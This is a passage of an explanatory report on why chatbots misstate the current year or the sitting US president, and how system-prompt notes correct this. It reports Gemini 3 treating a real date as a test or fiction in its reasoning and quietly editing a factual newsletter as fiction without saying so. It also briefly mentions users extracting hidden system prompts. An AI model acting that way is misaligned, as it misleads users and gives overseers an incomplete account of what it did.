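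If so, a developer who combines new pretraining data with old example conversations might get a chatbot whose stated year lags behind its pretraining data. Nobody has tested this, but it would fit a report by Willison, cited in the Stanford paper, that Google's image model Nano Banana placed December 2024 in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

The two years also seem to depend on different parts of the network. In the larger OLMo 2, a single direction in the hidden state at the last token of the year controls the tense. When the researchers copied the value along that direction from a prompt with a future year into a prompt with a past one, the verb usually changed to match. Random directions did not have this effect. To find which parts of the network affect the stated year, they switched off parts a few layers at a time, and the parts that mattered changed with the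 wording of the question. This evidence is weaker, because another method might still find a mechanism common to all the wordings.

### Three attempts to change the year

The researchers then tried three ways to make the smaller OLMo 2 take a different year as current: writing "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, fine-tuning the model on the shifted examples, and editing its weights. Each cell below gives the stated year, then the implied year.

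| Target | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the stated year | Edit aimed at the implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
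| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The system prompt column is for a version of the model that was fine-tuned with such a line in its prompts, always giving the year as 2023. Over 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, this version stated the exact target year in 94.6% of trials, and its verbs implied that year in 1.7%. The figures for the version without this fine-tuning were 50.7% and 1.4%. The fine-tuning evidently teaches a model to use the line when asked for the year, but has almost no effect on the verbs it uses.

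The 1.7% corresponds to six hits among 351 target years. The implied year never left the range from 2019 to 2030, so 339 of the targets, including distant years such as 1905 and 2223, were out of reach. The prompt succeeded for about half of the twelve years within the range, and some of those would probably have matched without it. A developer usually needs to move a model forward by only a year or two, and the experiment is much weaker evidence about shifts that small than the 1.7% suggests.

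Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the stated year almost exactly to its target. The implied year matched its target only for 2029, came within three years for 2017 and 2041, and otherwise mostly stayed near 2020. The implied years of 2040 and 2050 may overstate the shift, because the measure records only the first year in which the past tense becomes the less likely one. The researchers also used cross-entropy to compare the whole pattern of tenses with an ideal one, in which the past tense ends exactly at the target year. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave both tenses equal odds in every year would score 0.69. The models aimed at 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52, so fine-tuning seems to have muddled their tenses more than it shifted them.

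Weight editing could change either the stated year or the implied year, but each edit left the other year roughly unchanged. One edit set the stated year exactly in all eight cases, and another brought the implied year within six years of every target, with a nearly ideal pattern of tenses. The researchers do not report combining the two edits in one model, which would be the obvious next experiment.

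They repeated the system prompt test on nine models from two newer families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

| Model (billions of weights) | Stated year matches target | Implied year matches target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1) | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 (0.8) | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 (2) | 34.5% | 36.2% |
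| Qwen 3.5 (4) | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9) | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 (27) | 100% | 53.3% |

Model size explains little of this. The largest Gemma did far worse on the stated year than the one half its size. In two of the smaller models, the implied year followed the prompt more often than the stated year did, slightly in one and clearly in the other. The largest Qwen's 53.3% also shows that a prompt can move the implied year a long way in some models, since more than half of all targets lie outside 1950 to 2100.

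### From the year to the president's name

The tense result gives developers a reason not to test a date correction only by asking the chatbot what year it is. If the system prompt says "The current year is 2026", the chatbot will probably answer correctly, but it can do so by repeating that line. Other parts of its output that should change with the year may still be out of date.

The result does not imply that the president's name is as hard to change as the tense of a verb. The study gives no evidence that a model uses the implied year to choose between names, and one of its appendices suggests that it doesn't. The researchers asked OLMo 2 for the most recent holder of 18 recurring titles and honours, including US president, British prime minister, several Nobel Prizes and host of the Summer Olympics. They used three wordings for each, such as "The most recently inaugurated President of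 the United States is". The pretrained models named the holder at their 2023 cutoff in only 4% of cases. In 81% they gave a real but earlier holder, and in 15% they invented one. The verbs these models used implied 2023 and 2024, so a model can use verbs that imply the right year and still give outdated names. After fine-tuning on conversations, the models refused 54% of the questions, invented 5% of the answers and gave the current holder in 25%. These figures are averages over all 18 titles, so the models may do better on the presidency, which is better known than the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

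In another appendix, the prompts named events instead of years, for example "During the inauguration of the 47th US president in Washington, there". The models preferred the past tense throughout, even for the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. Their choice of tense seems to depend more on the digits of a year than on knowledge of when events happen.

A date in the question works better for names themselves, as it did in most of the conflicts that Hossain and colleagues found. A date in the prompt can also move a model's answers back to an earlier year. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, wanted to test forecasting on past events without hindsight, so they told models that their memory ended on 31 December of some earlier year and that they had learned nothing since. One of their examples is the president in 2022, where the right answer is Joe Biden even for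 a model that would otherwise name Donald Trump.

Telling three large models to answer as if they had an earlier knowledge cutoff changed 82.5% of their answers to 675 questions about facts. Each question had two options, and any change of answer counted as a success, so random answers would have scored 50%. The instruction also moved about 70% of definitions towards a word's older meaning, but it worked for only 19.2% of questions in which a later event affects the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its cutoff is in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

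The low figure for indirect questions varies greatly with the model and the questions selected. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored about 70% on them. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept only questions that all their models answered correctly when given no cutoff. When given one, GPT-4o changed 57% of its answers to these questions, compared with 14% in the earlier test with the same instruction. The figure rose to 77% when the model first had to restate its cutoff.

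A model told to answer as of an earlier date can still use later knowledge. Asai and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, telling it to answer as of a cutoff date before the event. Even when the cutoff was nine years before the event, this instruction alone failed for a quarter of the events. Making the model restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it reduced the failures to 11%.

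"Who is the president?" is a favourable case for this method because the answer is the changed fact itself. Also, to answer as of an earlier year, a model only has to choose among names already in its weights. But a model with data up to 2023 and "December 2026" in its system prompt can infer that an election has taken place, not who won it.

### Obama in December

Some questions contain a partial date whose meaning depends on the current date. In informal tests, when asked to say in one word whether Barack Obama was still serving as president in December, GPT-4.1 (released by OpenAI in April 2025) answered "Yes" with a probability close to 100%. Most people would take "December" to mean last December, and Obama left office in January 2017. The result was the same for other months and when the question named George Washington instead. Models from Anthropic and Google made similar mistakes.

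The training data of these models must mention the end of Obama's presidency many times, so missing knowledge cannot be the cause. The model may read the question as something like "in any December of his presidency". A Gemini model gave a similar reading when asked to explain why it had said mammoths were still alive in December. The model may also infer the missing year from the topic. GPT-4.1 put almost all its probability on "yes" when asked whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, but only 20% when the date was 12 December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so the day and month alone seem to have suggested the year.

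A date in the system prompt might not be enough to prevent this. GPT-5 made the same kind of mistake with minimal reasoning, even though OpenAI's hidden prompt had probably given it the date. A useful follow-up would compare "in December", "last December" and "in December 2025", each with and without the date in the system prompt. If only "in December 2025" worked, even with the date in the prompt, the model would have both the fact and the date but fail to connect them.

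### Gemini 3 and the date

Google's Gemini models have repeatedly treated a correct date as an error. In April 2025 a user of Gemini 2.5 posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum. The model's reasoning had attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock. When the user objected, the model generated an apology and then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

The best-known case involved Gemini 3, which Google released on 18 November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with early access, told the model that it was 2025, and it kept accusing him of trying to trick it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account. Karpathy showed the model news articles, images and Wikipedia entries, but it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways". He then noticed that he had left the search tool off, and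 when he turned it on, the model found the same kind of evidence itself and accepted the year. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), other users described similar arguments with chatbots over who held political office.

Karpathy suspected that his early version had a "stale system prompt". If that prompt contained an old date, the model was following the developer's text over the user's, which is often what developers want. The case would then be little evidence about the weights. Mowshowitz also quotes Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI. A stale prompt can't explain her case, because her system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 still treated the date as part of a fictional scenario and edited her factual newsletter as fiction. It did not mention this in its suggestions.

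The behaviour persisted three months later. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post, gives examples from February 2026. When a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had taken search results about a second Trump term, with JD Vance as vice-president, for "alternate reality or satire". In another reasoning text, the model cited the date in its own prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. The user found that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so checking only the replies would have missed the problem.

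Blair suspects that Google trained the model too heavily on evaluations, so that it treats anything unusual as another evaluation. A commenter on the February post wondered whether training against malicious instructions had made the model too suspicious of its context. Neither has tested their explanation. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* describes a related weakness, in which the model may fall back on its training data if a prompt sets up a scenario that contradicts real-world facts, such as one where crabs have never existed. News from after the cutoff can also contradict the training data, and the model has no sure way to distinguish it from an invented scenario.

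Another commenter suggested training the model to expect its knowledge to be months out of date and search results to be surprising. The Stanford experiment gives this some support, since practice with a single line about the year raised correct use of that line from 50.7% to 94.6%. But the experiment measured only the year the model gave in its answer, and Gemini 3 could answer as though it were 2026 while treating the year as fiction in its reasoning.

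## Correcting the answer with a line in the system prompt

If the system prompt gives only the date, the model still has to work out who is president on that date. A developer can avoid this step by putting the president's name in the prompt too. Anthropic has done this for its chatbot Claude since May 2025. It publishes the prompts, so outsiders can see how it worded the correction and which models received it.

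### How a stated fact changes the prediction

A line added to the system prompt changes the model's context without changing its weights. In pretraining text, an article that names the president in its first paragraph nearly always uses the same name when it mentions the president again. Repeating names from earlier in the text therefore improves the model's predictions, so pretraining strengthens this tendency. Post-training strengthens it further for the system prompt, because developers train the model to follow what they write there.

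Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of the effect. If q is the question and s is a statement that the new president holds the office, then

p(new | s, q) / p(old | s, q) = [p(new | q) / p(old | q)] × [p(s | new, q) / p(s | old, q)].

The first factor on the right is the odds of the new name without the statement. The second is how much more often such a statement occurs in texts that go on to give the new name than in texts that go on to give the old one. In the earlier example with 1,200 sentences, the old name had a probability of 75%, so the odds of the new name were 1 to 3. If the second factor is 100, the odds become 33 to 1 and the probability of the new name rises to 97%. But if the weights gave the new name odds of only 1 to 1,000, the same statement would raise its probability to only about 9%. These figures are invented and a real model only approximates the rule, but they show how the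 same statement could correct one model and fail on another.

The line can help whether the model never saw the fact in training or saw it but does not produce it, because the name is in the context either way. However, the model does not learn the fact, so if the developer deletes the line, the old answer returns in the next conversation.

Anthropic's archive contains no measurements of how well its line about the president works. The closest measurement is the Stanford experiment on the current year, in which a small model used a line about the year much more reliably after training with such lines.

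### The wording of the note

The first prompts with the note are those for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the large and medium versions of Claude, in a 2025 copy of Anthropic's *System Prompts*. The 74-word note begins with the November 2024 election and its winner. It then lists two things Claude can tell a user who asks about the election: that Trump, who took office on 20 January 2025, is "the current president of the United States", and, again, that he defeated Kamala Harris. Anthropic instructs Claude not to mention any of this unless it is relevant to the user's query.

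Anthropic does not explain the wording, but the purpose of most parts is fairly clear. The sentence about the president uses nearly the same words as the question a user is likely to ask. The inauguration date distinguishes Trump's second term from his first and places the event before the knowledge cutoff, which the prompt gives a few lines earlier. The year 2024 and Harris's name make the election harder to confuse with the one in 2020, when Trump's opponent was Biden.

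The note also exempts the election result from the instruction just before it, in which Anthropic tells Claude to neither agree with nor deny claims about events after January 2025. A model that misdated the inauguration by a few days could apply that instruction to it and refuse to say who was president. Permission to state the election result should prevent this. The permission covers questions about "the election, or the US election" but does not mention the presidency. This probably makes little difference, because the sentence naming the president is in the context whatever the user asks.

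The instruction about relevance is meant to keep the model from mentioning the note where it doesn't apply. The note is part of every conversation, including those about recipes or computer code, and a model may assume the developer wants it to bring up anything in its system prompt. Without the instruction, a user who asked about the French presidency might also get an update on American politics.

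The note uses the word "current" without giving an end date. If Anthropic still served one of these models with the same note after 20 January 2029, the correction would itself produce an outdated answer.

### Which models have it

Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) is a later copy of the archive, with dates for most prompts. The table gives the first published prompt for each model from Claude 4 to Opus 4.7 and the reliable cutoff stated in that prompt.

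| Model | Date of prompt | Stated reliable cutoff | Time from inauguration to cutoff | Note present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | End of January 2025 | 11 days | Yes |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | End of January 2025 | 11 days | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | End of January 2025 | 11 days | Yes |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | End of January 2025 | 11 days | Yes |
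| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | End of May 2025 | 4 months | No |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | End of May 2025 | 4 months | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | Beginning of August 2025 | 6 months | No |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | End of January 2026 | 12 months | No |

The current version of Anthropic's *System prompts* states that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses in other chats, so a "No" in the table means only that the published version lacks the note.

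Willison compared the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and attributed the note's disappearance to the newer cutoff. Other releases fit this explanation less well. The note was missing from the prompt for Opus 4.5 and returned in the one for Opus 4.6, although the two models had the same stated cutoff. Sonnet 4.6, released twelve days after Opus 4.6, did not have the note.

Anthropic probably left the note out of the Opus 4.5 prompt on purpose. When it revised the prompts for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on 18 January 2026, it kept the note in the Sonnet and Haiku prompts but did not add it to the Opus prompt.

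Anthropic kept the note in older models' system prompts after newer models could do without it. Opus 4.6 still had it on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026). The note's "removal" in Opus 4.7 means that the new model started without it.

For these reasons, the removal is weaker evidence about the cause of the error than Willison's comparison suggests. If thin coverage of the new presidency were the only cause, the note should have been necessary for both models or for neither, since they have the same reliable cutoff. Opus 4.5 may have had more coverage than that cutoff implies, because Anthropic says its training data runs to August 2025. But unless Opus 4.6 was trained on quite different text, the difference between the two models must come from post-training or from how cautious Anthropic was at each release.

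### Why correct a fact from before the cutoff?

Anthropic gives Claude 4 a reliable cutoff eleven days after the inauguration, so the model should have been able to name the president. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a cutoff at the end of October 2024 and could not have learned who won the election, yet its February 2025 prompt contains no note about the result. If Anthropic had meant the note to supply facts that a model never saw, Sonnet 3.7 was the model that needed it.

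Users can reasonably expect more from Claude 4 than from Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic instructed Sonnet 3.7 to tell users that it could not know about events after its cutoff. For a model with an October 2024 cutoff, "I can't know who won" is unhelpful but accurate. The same reply from Claude 4 would be a mistake, and denying that Trump was president would be worse.

The model could make that mistake because its training data contained only weeks of text about the new presidency. Willison's explanation, a learned denial carried over from 2020, is also possible. The archive suggests a broader version of it. In November 2024 Anthropic instructed Claude Sonnet 3.5 never to imply that events after its cutoff were "unverified or rumors", presumably because the model had been doing so. Since the instruction covers all kinds of news, Claude may have had a general habit of doubting recent events, like the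 one Gemini 3 showed a year later. In that case Trump's claims about 2020 would be at most part of the cause.

Anthropic's own prompt may have contributed. It instructs Claude 4 to answer as "a highly informed individual in January 2025" would if they were talking to somebody from today's date. Stating a month should help, since a date in the question often makes a model give the newer of two stored names. But Biden was president until noon on 20 January, so the month fits both Biden and Trump. An easy test would be to change "January 2025" to "31 January 2025" and leave out the note. The ambiguous month would not explain Opus 4.6, whose prompt has the same sentence with May 2025.

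Anthropic probably also weighed the note's length against the publicity a wrong answer would bring. The note takes up 74 words in a prompt of several thousand, and a chatbot that denies who is president makes the news, so Anthropic might reasonably keep the note even if the model rarely failed without it. The note disappears and comes back, which looks more like a decision for each model than habit. Anthropic may have tried the question without the note before deciding, but it has not described any such test in the archive. Habit could keep an unneeded line in place, because somebody has to run a test before deleting it, but it does not easily explain why a deleted line would return.

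### One fact or a rule for every office

The prompt for Opus 4.7 relies on a general rule instead of stating who the president is. When a user asks about current news, such as the status of elected officials, Claude should give the most recent information it has, acknowledge that it may be outdated, and direct the user to web search. The prompts for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 contain the same wording, and the Claude 4 prompt had a shorter version alongside the note about the president.

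This rule handles the question adequately. A model with a cutoff in January 2026, asked in December 2026, should name Trump and add that this may have changed. The caveat turns out to be unnecessary, but the model can't determine that from its weights. If an office changed hands in the summer of 2026, a model following the same rule will name the former holder and warn that this may have changed. The answer is still outdated, but the user has a reason to check it.

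The rule is less certain to help when the model has learned the successor's name but gives the predecessor's a higher probability. It asks for the most recent information, much like the instruction to answer with the current fact, which worked much less well than a date in experiments by Hossain and colleagues. However, Anthropic's prompt also states the month of the cutoff, and it is an open question whether the combination works in a finished chatbot. A line that names the officeholder does not rely on the model to recall the successor's name.

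On the other hand, naming every officeholder would be impractical. At ten words each, the 1,342 facts in the study by Elbadry and colleagues would add more than 13,000 words to every conversation, and somebody would have to keep them all up to date. It therefore makes sense to use the rule for most offices and add individual lines only for a few facts that many people ask about and the model gets wrong.

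The rule also has drawbacks. Claude gives a warning with both right and wrong answers, so users may learn to skip it. Anthropic tries to limit this by instructing Claude to mention its cutoff only when relevant. Claude can also be noncommittal when a user is right. If a user correctly reports that a governor resigned last week, Claude should neither confirm nor deny it without a search. This is sensible for a model that cannot check, but it doesn't much help a user who wants to discuss the resignation.

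### A new event in the summer of 2026

Anthropic used this method again when an event affected its own products. On 9 August, Willison (2026) quoted a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt about two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released both models on 9 June and suspended access three days later to comply with US Department of Commerce export controls. The Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

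The reliable cutoff of Opus 5 is the end of May 2026, before these events, so the model is missing the fact altogether, unlike in the case of the president. Anthropic also worded this passage more carefully than the older note. It states that Claude knows of the events "only from this notice", which explains to the model why its training contains nothing about them. It instructs Claude to confirm the events if asked and not to deny that the suspension happened. Claude should describe the policy itself fairly, without a personal opinion, and refer users to the company's statement.

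At the end of the passage, Anthropic warns that things may have changed since it wrote the notice and tells Claude to look for newer information when it can search. The president note includes neither. If the government imposed new controls, the notice would be incomplete, but a model that followed it would at least not present it as the latest news.

The export-control notice was still in the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page with the prompt in English. That version has the general rule on officeholders but no note about the president. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) has both the president note and the export-control notice. The Opus 4.6 prompt has the president note but not the export-control notice, although the model's cutoff is a year before the suspension. A user who asked Opus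 4.6 about the suspension with web search off would presumably learn only that Claude could not confirm it. Anthropic evidently decides whether to include such lines model by model, and the same question can get different answers from different Anthropic models.

Other lines in these prompts correct outdated facts too. Between 30 October and 9 November 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in the list of its latest models in the Opus 4.6 prompt. The weights of Opus 4.6 did not change and contained neither name.

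A line about a helpline is closer to the president case. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a charity, closed its helpline in 2023. Since at least February 2026, Anthropic has instructed Claude to refer users to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead. The models' training data almost certainly covered the closure, but it must also have included years of web pages recommending the old helpline. The instruction is still in the prompt for Opus 5, which no longer has the president note. This difference fits the frequency account. People write about a sitting president every day, so the right name soon becomes the more common one in newer data, whereas few people write about a helpline that has closed. Anthropic may also have kept the instruction out of caution, since the wrong referral could harm a person in distress.

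### What happens to a patch when the next model arrives

In 2024 Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, said that changing the system prompt is a "less robust but faster" way to solve a problem than training, and that the developer can train the behaviour into the model later. The archive contains a likely example of this. In November 2024 Anthropic instructed Sonnet 3.5 not to begin replies with phrases like "I aim to be direct". Three months later, the prompt for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, no longer had the instruction.

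Drew Breunig, who writes about building software with language models, found the same pattern when he compared the prompts for Sonnet 3.7 and Claude 4. The Sonnet 3.7 prompt included instructions to count letters one at a time, to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before solving it, and to avoid hackneyed imagery in poems. The Claude 4 prompts omit these fixes for well-known weaknesses and include new ones, such as the note about the president and a ban on opening a reply with praise for the user's question.

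Breunig's comparison shows that Anthropic dropped the instructions, but not why. Training may have made them unnecessary, or the company may have found that they did not work or that the fault no longer mattered enough to justify the extra text. To find out, someone would have to give the old and new models the same puzzles without the instructions.

An instruction removed for one model can also return for a later one. The prompts for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 tell Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic left this out for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. By late October 2026, the instruction was in the prompt for Opus 5. The note about the president was likewise absent for Opus 4.5 and returned with Opus 4.6. Developers should therefore repeat the test for each new model, because it may fail where the previous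 one succeeded.

A habit of speech goes away only if the developer changes the training examples or the feedback, but newer pretraining data can correct an outdated fact without anyone intending it. The president note may have become unnecessary simply because the later models were trained on more text about Trump's second term. Developers can also deliberately train a prompted correction into the weights.

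### Prompts that other developers keep to themselves

It is hard to establish how common such notes are elsewhere. Willison describes Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes its chatbots' system prompts, which may be slightly too strong, since xAI began posting prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025. Willison also points out that Anthropic's archive leaves out the descriptions of tools such as web search. These descriptions are also part of the context and could affect whether Claude looks up an officeholder or answers from stored knowledge.

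Evidence about other companies' system prompts comes mostly from users who get a model to reveal them. Users found a knowledge cutoff and the current date in GPT-5's prompt, but neither gives the result of the November 2024 election. GPT-5 would need the president's name from a web search, later training, or a line in the prompt that outsiders have not seen. Extracted text is also less reliable than a published prompt, because a model can leave out parts or make them up.

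Meta may have added a line like Anthropic's in January 2025, since it would have been the quickest correction. But if the chatbot already had a search result reporting Trump's swearing-in, the line would have repeated a fact already in the context. It might still have helped, because post-training gives the developer's text more weight than a web page, and because "Trump is the current president" answers the question more directly than a report that he was sworn in.

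## Where an added instruction fails

Even if a note naming the president is accurate and well worded, some users may still get the wrong name. The simplest reason is that many of them use products without the note. Anthropic's published system prompts apply to its own website and apps, but not to its API, through which other companies' software uses the same models. A travel agency that builds an assistant on Claude Opus 4.6 starts with an empty system prompt and a model that has whatever fault made Anthropic add the note. The agency can add the president's name to the prompt itself, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

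The agency may not even know what text its model receives. In their study of Vietnam's provincial reform, Phan and Nguyen accessed some models through a reseller and tested whether these could state the date without being given it. GPT-5.5 stated it correctly in all seven attempts, so OpenAI or the reseller had probably added it to the prompt. GPT-6 and three other models from the same reseller could not state it.

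### When stored knowledge wins

The model's weights may still favour a different name from the one in the note. This is a context-memory conflict, like the one behind Meta AI's reply with two names. In most experiments on such conflicts, researchers put a false answer before a factual question and count how often the model repeats it instead of giving its own. A high count is good for a developer who wants the model to accept a true correction.

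Models usually repeat a false statement from the prompt when nothing else interferes. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works. With one false sentence before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered first and the next message presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

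In that version, models were also less likely to follow the false sentence when the question's subject was more famous. Each tenfold increase in the subject's Wikipedia page views lowered the odds by roughly 60 to 70%. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 84.6% of the most obscure third of the questions and on 53.8% of the most famous third. This fits the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule. The presidency is a very famous subject, so a note correcting the president's name may be less likely to work. But a note in the system prompt has the advantage of coming before the model has given any answer. It is less likely to work late in a conversation where the wrong name already appears.

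The user's request also affects whether a model follows the document. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, they nearly always did, but they still followed the document in 6 to 71% of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied the task more systematically. They first recorded what each of six models believed, counting only answers the model gave to every wording of the question. They then wrote passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly, and used them in several tasks. Contradiction made little difference when the models only had to copy out a sentence, but all six did worse with a contradicting passage when they had to answer from the passage alone. In that task, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with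 agreeing ones. GPT-5.2 also had trouble ignoring a passage when told to rely on its own knowledge. It was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and only 33.7% with a plausible one.

Whether a note works could therefore depend on how plausible it is to the model. A statement that Trump is president should be plausible to most models. If Willison is right that some models have learned to reject claims that Trump won, the note would be least effective in the models that need it. Sun and colleagues also found that stored knowledge biases models that grade other models' answers, so an older model used to check the president's name may mark correct answers wrong.

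Facts that change over time, such as who holds an office, seem to be the hardest to override with an added note. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Marjanović and colleagues measured how far a contradicting passage shifted a model's answers, comparing facts that never change with facts that change or that people dispute. Answers about unchanging facts shifted most, and how often a fact changed predicted resistance better than how well known it was. One possible reason is that a model trained on sentences naming many different presidents treats another such sentence as a statement about some other year.

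Changeability has a real but small effect. Jeripity Venkata gives the correlation as −0.27, compared with −0.10 for fame, so changeability accounts for only about 7% of the variation. He looked for a similar effect in his own questions, using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, and found none. This may be because his questions concern facts like the director of a film, which don't change however often people edit the entry.

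Inside the network, the name from the context often ranks first at some layer but does not become the final answer. In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) tested 500 questions whose accompanying text conflicted with a model's memory. After each layer, they calculated which token the model would have chosen if it had stopped there. In 282 cases the right answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final prediction, and in 128 of these it stayed first until the last layer. In their explanation, the attention parts of the network bring in the answer from the text, and later feed-forward layers, which seem to store facts, overwrite it with the memorised one. They note that some changes in rank may be ordinary reasoning.

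These experiments probably make the problem look worse than it is for a note like Anthropic's. Augenstein's group found that models resist realistic documents less often than artificial ones, and that they make more use of text that is assertive and to the point. Anthropic's note is assertive and to the point, but it sits in a prompt of several thousand words, and models use long contexts less faithfully. Jeripity Venkata also put the false sentences in the user's message and left the system prompt empty. Post-training teaches models to give the developer's text more weight, so a note in the system prompt may work better.

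### What should follow from the note

A new president brings a new vice-president and a new cabinet, and makes the previous president a former one. Changes that follow logically from a corrected fact are called *ripple effects*. Ideally, a model given the note would update these facts too and leave unrelated ones, such as who is president of France, unchanged.

ViAdminShift, Phan and Nguyen's benchmark, is well suited to testing this because Vietnam's reform took effect on a single day and official tables show how it affected all 10,035 wards, the smallest administrative units. If one province merged into another, all its wards now belong to the province it joined. Eleven provinces did not change, so questions about them test whether a model changes answers that should stay the same.

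When the researchers asked which province the area of a former province belonged to, GPT-6 named the successor of all 29 provinces that had merged into one with a different name, although the question did not mention the reform. But when they asked which province a ward in one of those former provinces belonged to, it gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. It apparently had the information needed to answer correctly but did not combine it. The wording may explain part of the gap, because asking which province the area of another province belongs to already suggests a merger. Beginning the question with "After the 2025 reorganization" raised the share of right answers about wards by 48 to 100 percentage points in the 19 models that had information about the reform and that the researchers accessed through an API.

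A model cannot infer every consequence of a fact it is given. Most wards also merged or changed their names, and their new names do not follow from the provincial merger. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and two other models gave the correct new province for 68 to 84% of wards but the correct new ward for at most 4%. Similarly, a note saying that Trump is president does not let a model whose training data end in 2023 infer that JD Vance is vice-president.

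The researchers also tried giving models only a date and letting them work out the rest. The table shows how often models then gave only the old province on 80 questions about wards whose province had changed. "Reasoning" means the model works through the question before answering.

| Where the date appears | Old province only, without reasoning | Old province only, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
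| Nowhere | 78–100% | 78–100% |
| System prompt ("today is ...") | 19–100%, and at least 68% in 10 of 12 models | 0–78% |
| An earlier message or the result of a date tool | 69–99% | Tested on one model |
| The question ("as of ...") | 1–86% | 0% in seven of eight models, 31% in the other |

Phan and Nguyen suggest that the model may read a date in the system prompt as the current date, and a date in the question as a limit on what the user is asking about. This is a problem for developers, who control the system prompt but not the question. The figures come from single runs, and the researchers planned this part of the study only after seeing earlier results. They also did not test a system prompt that stated the reform, which would have been the closest equivalent of Anthropic's note.

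Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta, is a partial exception. Its standard template, the fixed text that software wraps around every conversation, includes the knowledge cutoff and today's date. The model named only the new province for 55% of wards with those lines and for 9% without them. Meta presumably trained it with such lines, which would fit the Stanford result that training a model with a line about the year makes it use that line.

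Telling a model about a change can also make it get questions wrong that it previously got right. When the question mentioned the reform or just a date, the accuracy of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 on wards in unchanged provinces fell by about 20 percentage points, because they placed some of those wards in a neighbouring province. The accuracy of GPT-6 and most of the Claude models that had learned of the reform barely changed. A hint can also make a model look better informed than it is. MiniMax-M3 scored 0% on the changed wards when the question didn't mention the reform and 43% when it did, probably by guessing which neighbour each province had joined.

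The context may also contain older text that contradicts the correction, for example when a user pastes in an article from 2024. Seven small models without knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers to 14 to 30% of questions when given both an old and a new passage, compared with 2 to 19% when given only the new one. Labelling each passage with its date helped by at most four percentage points.

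### Lines that surface uninvited

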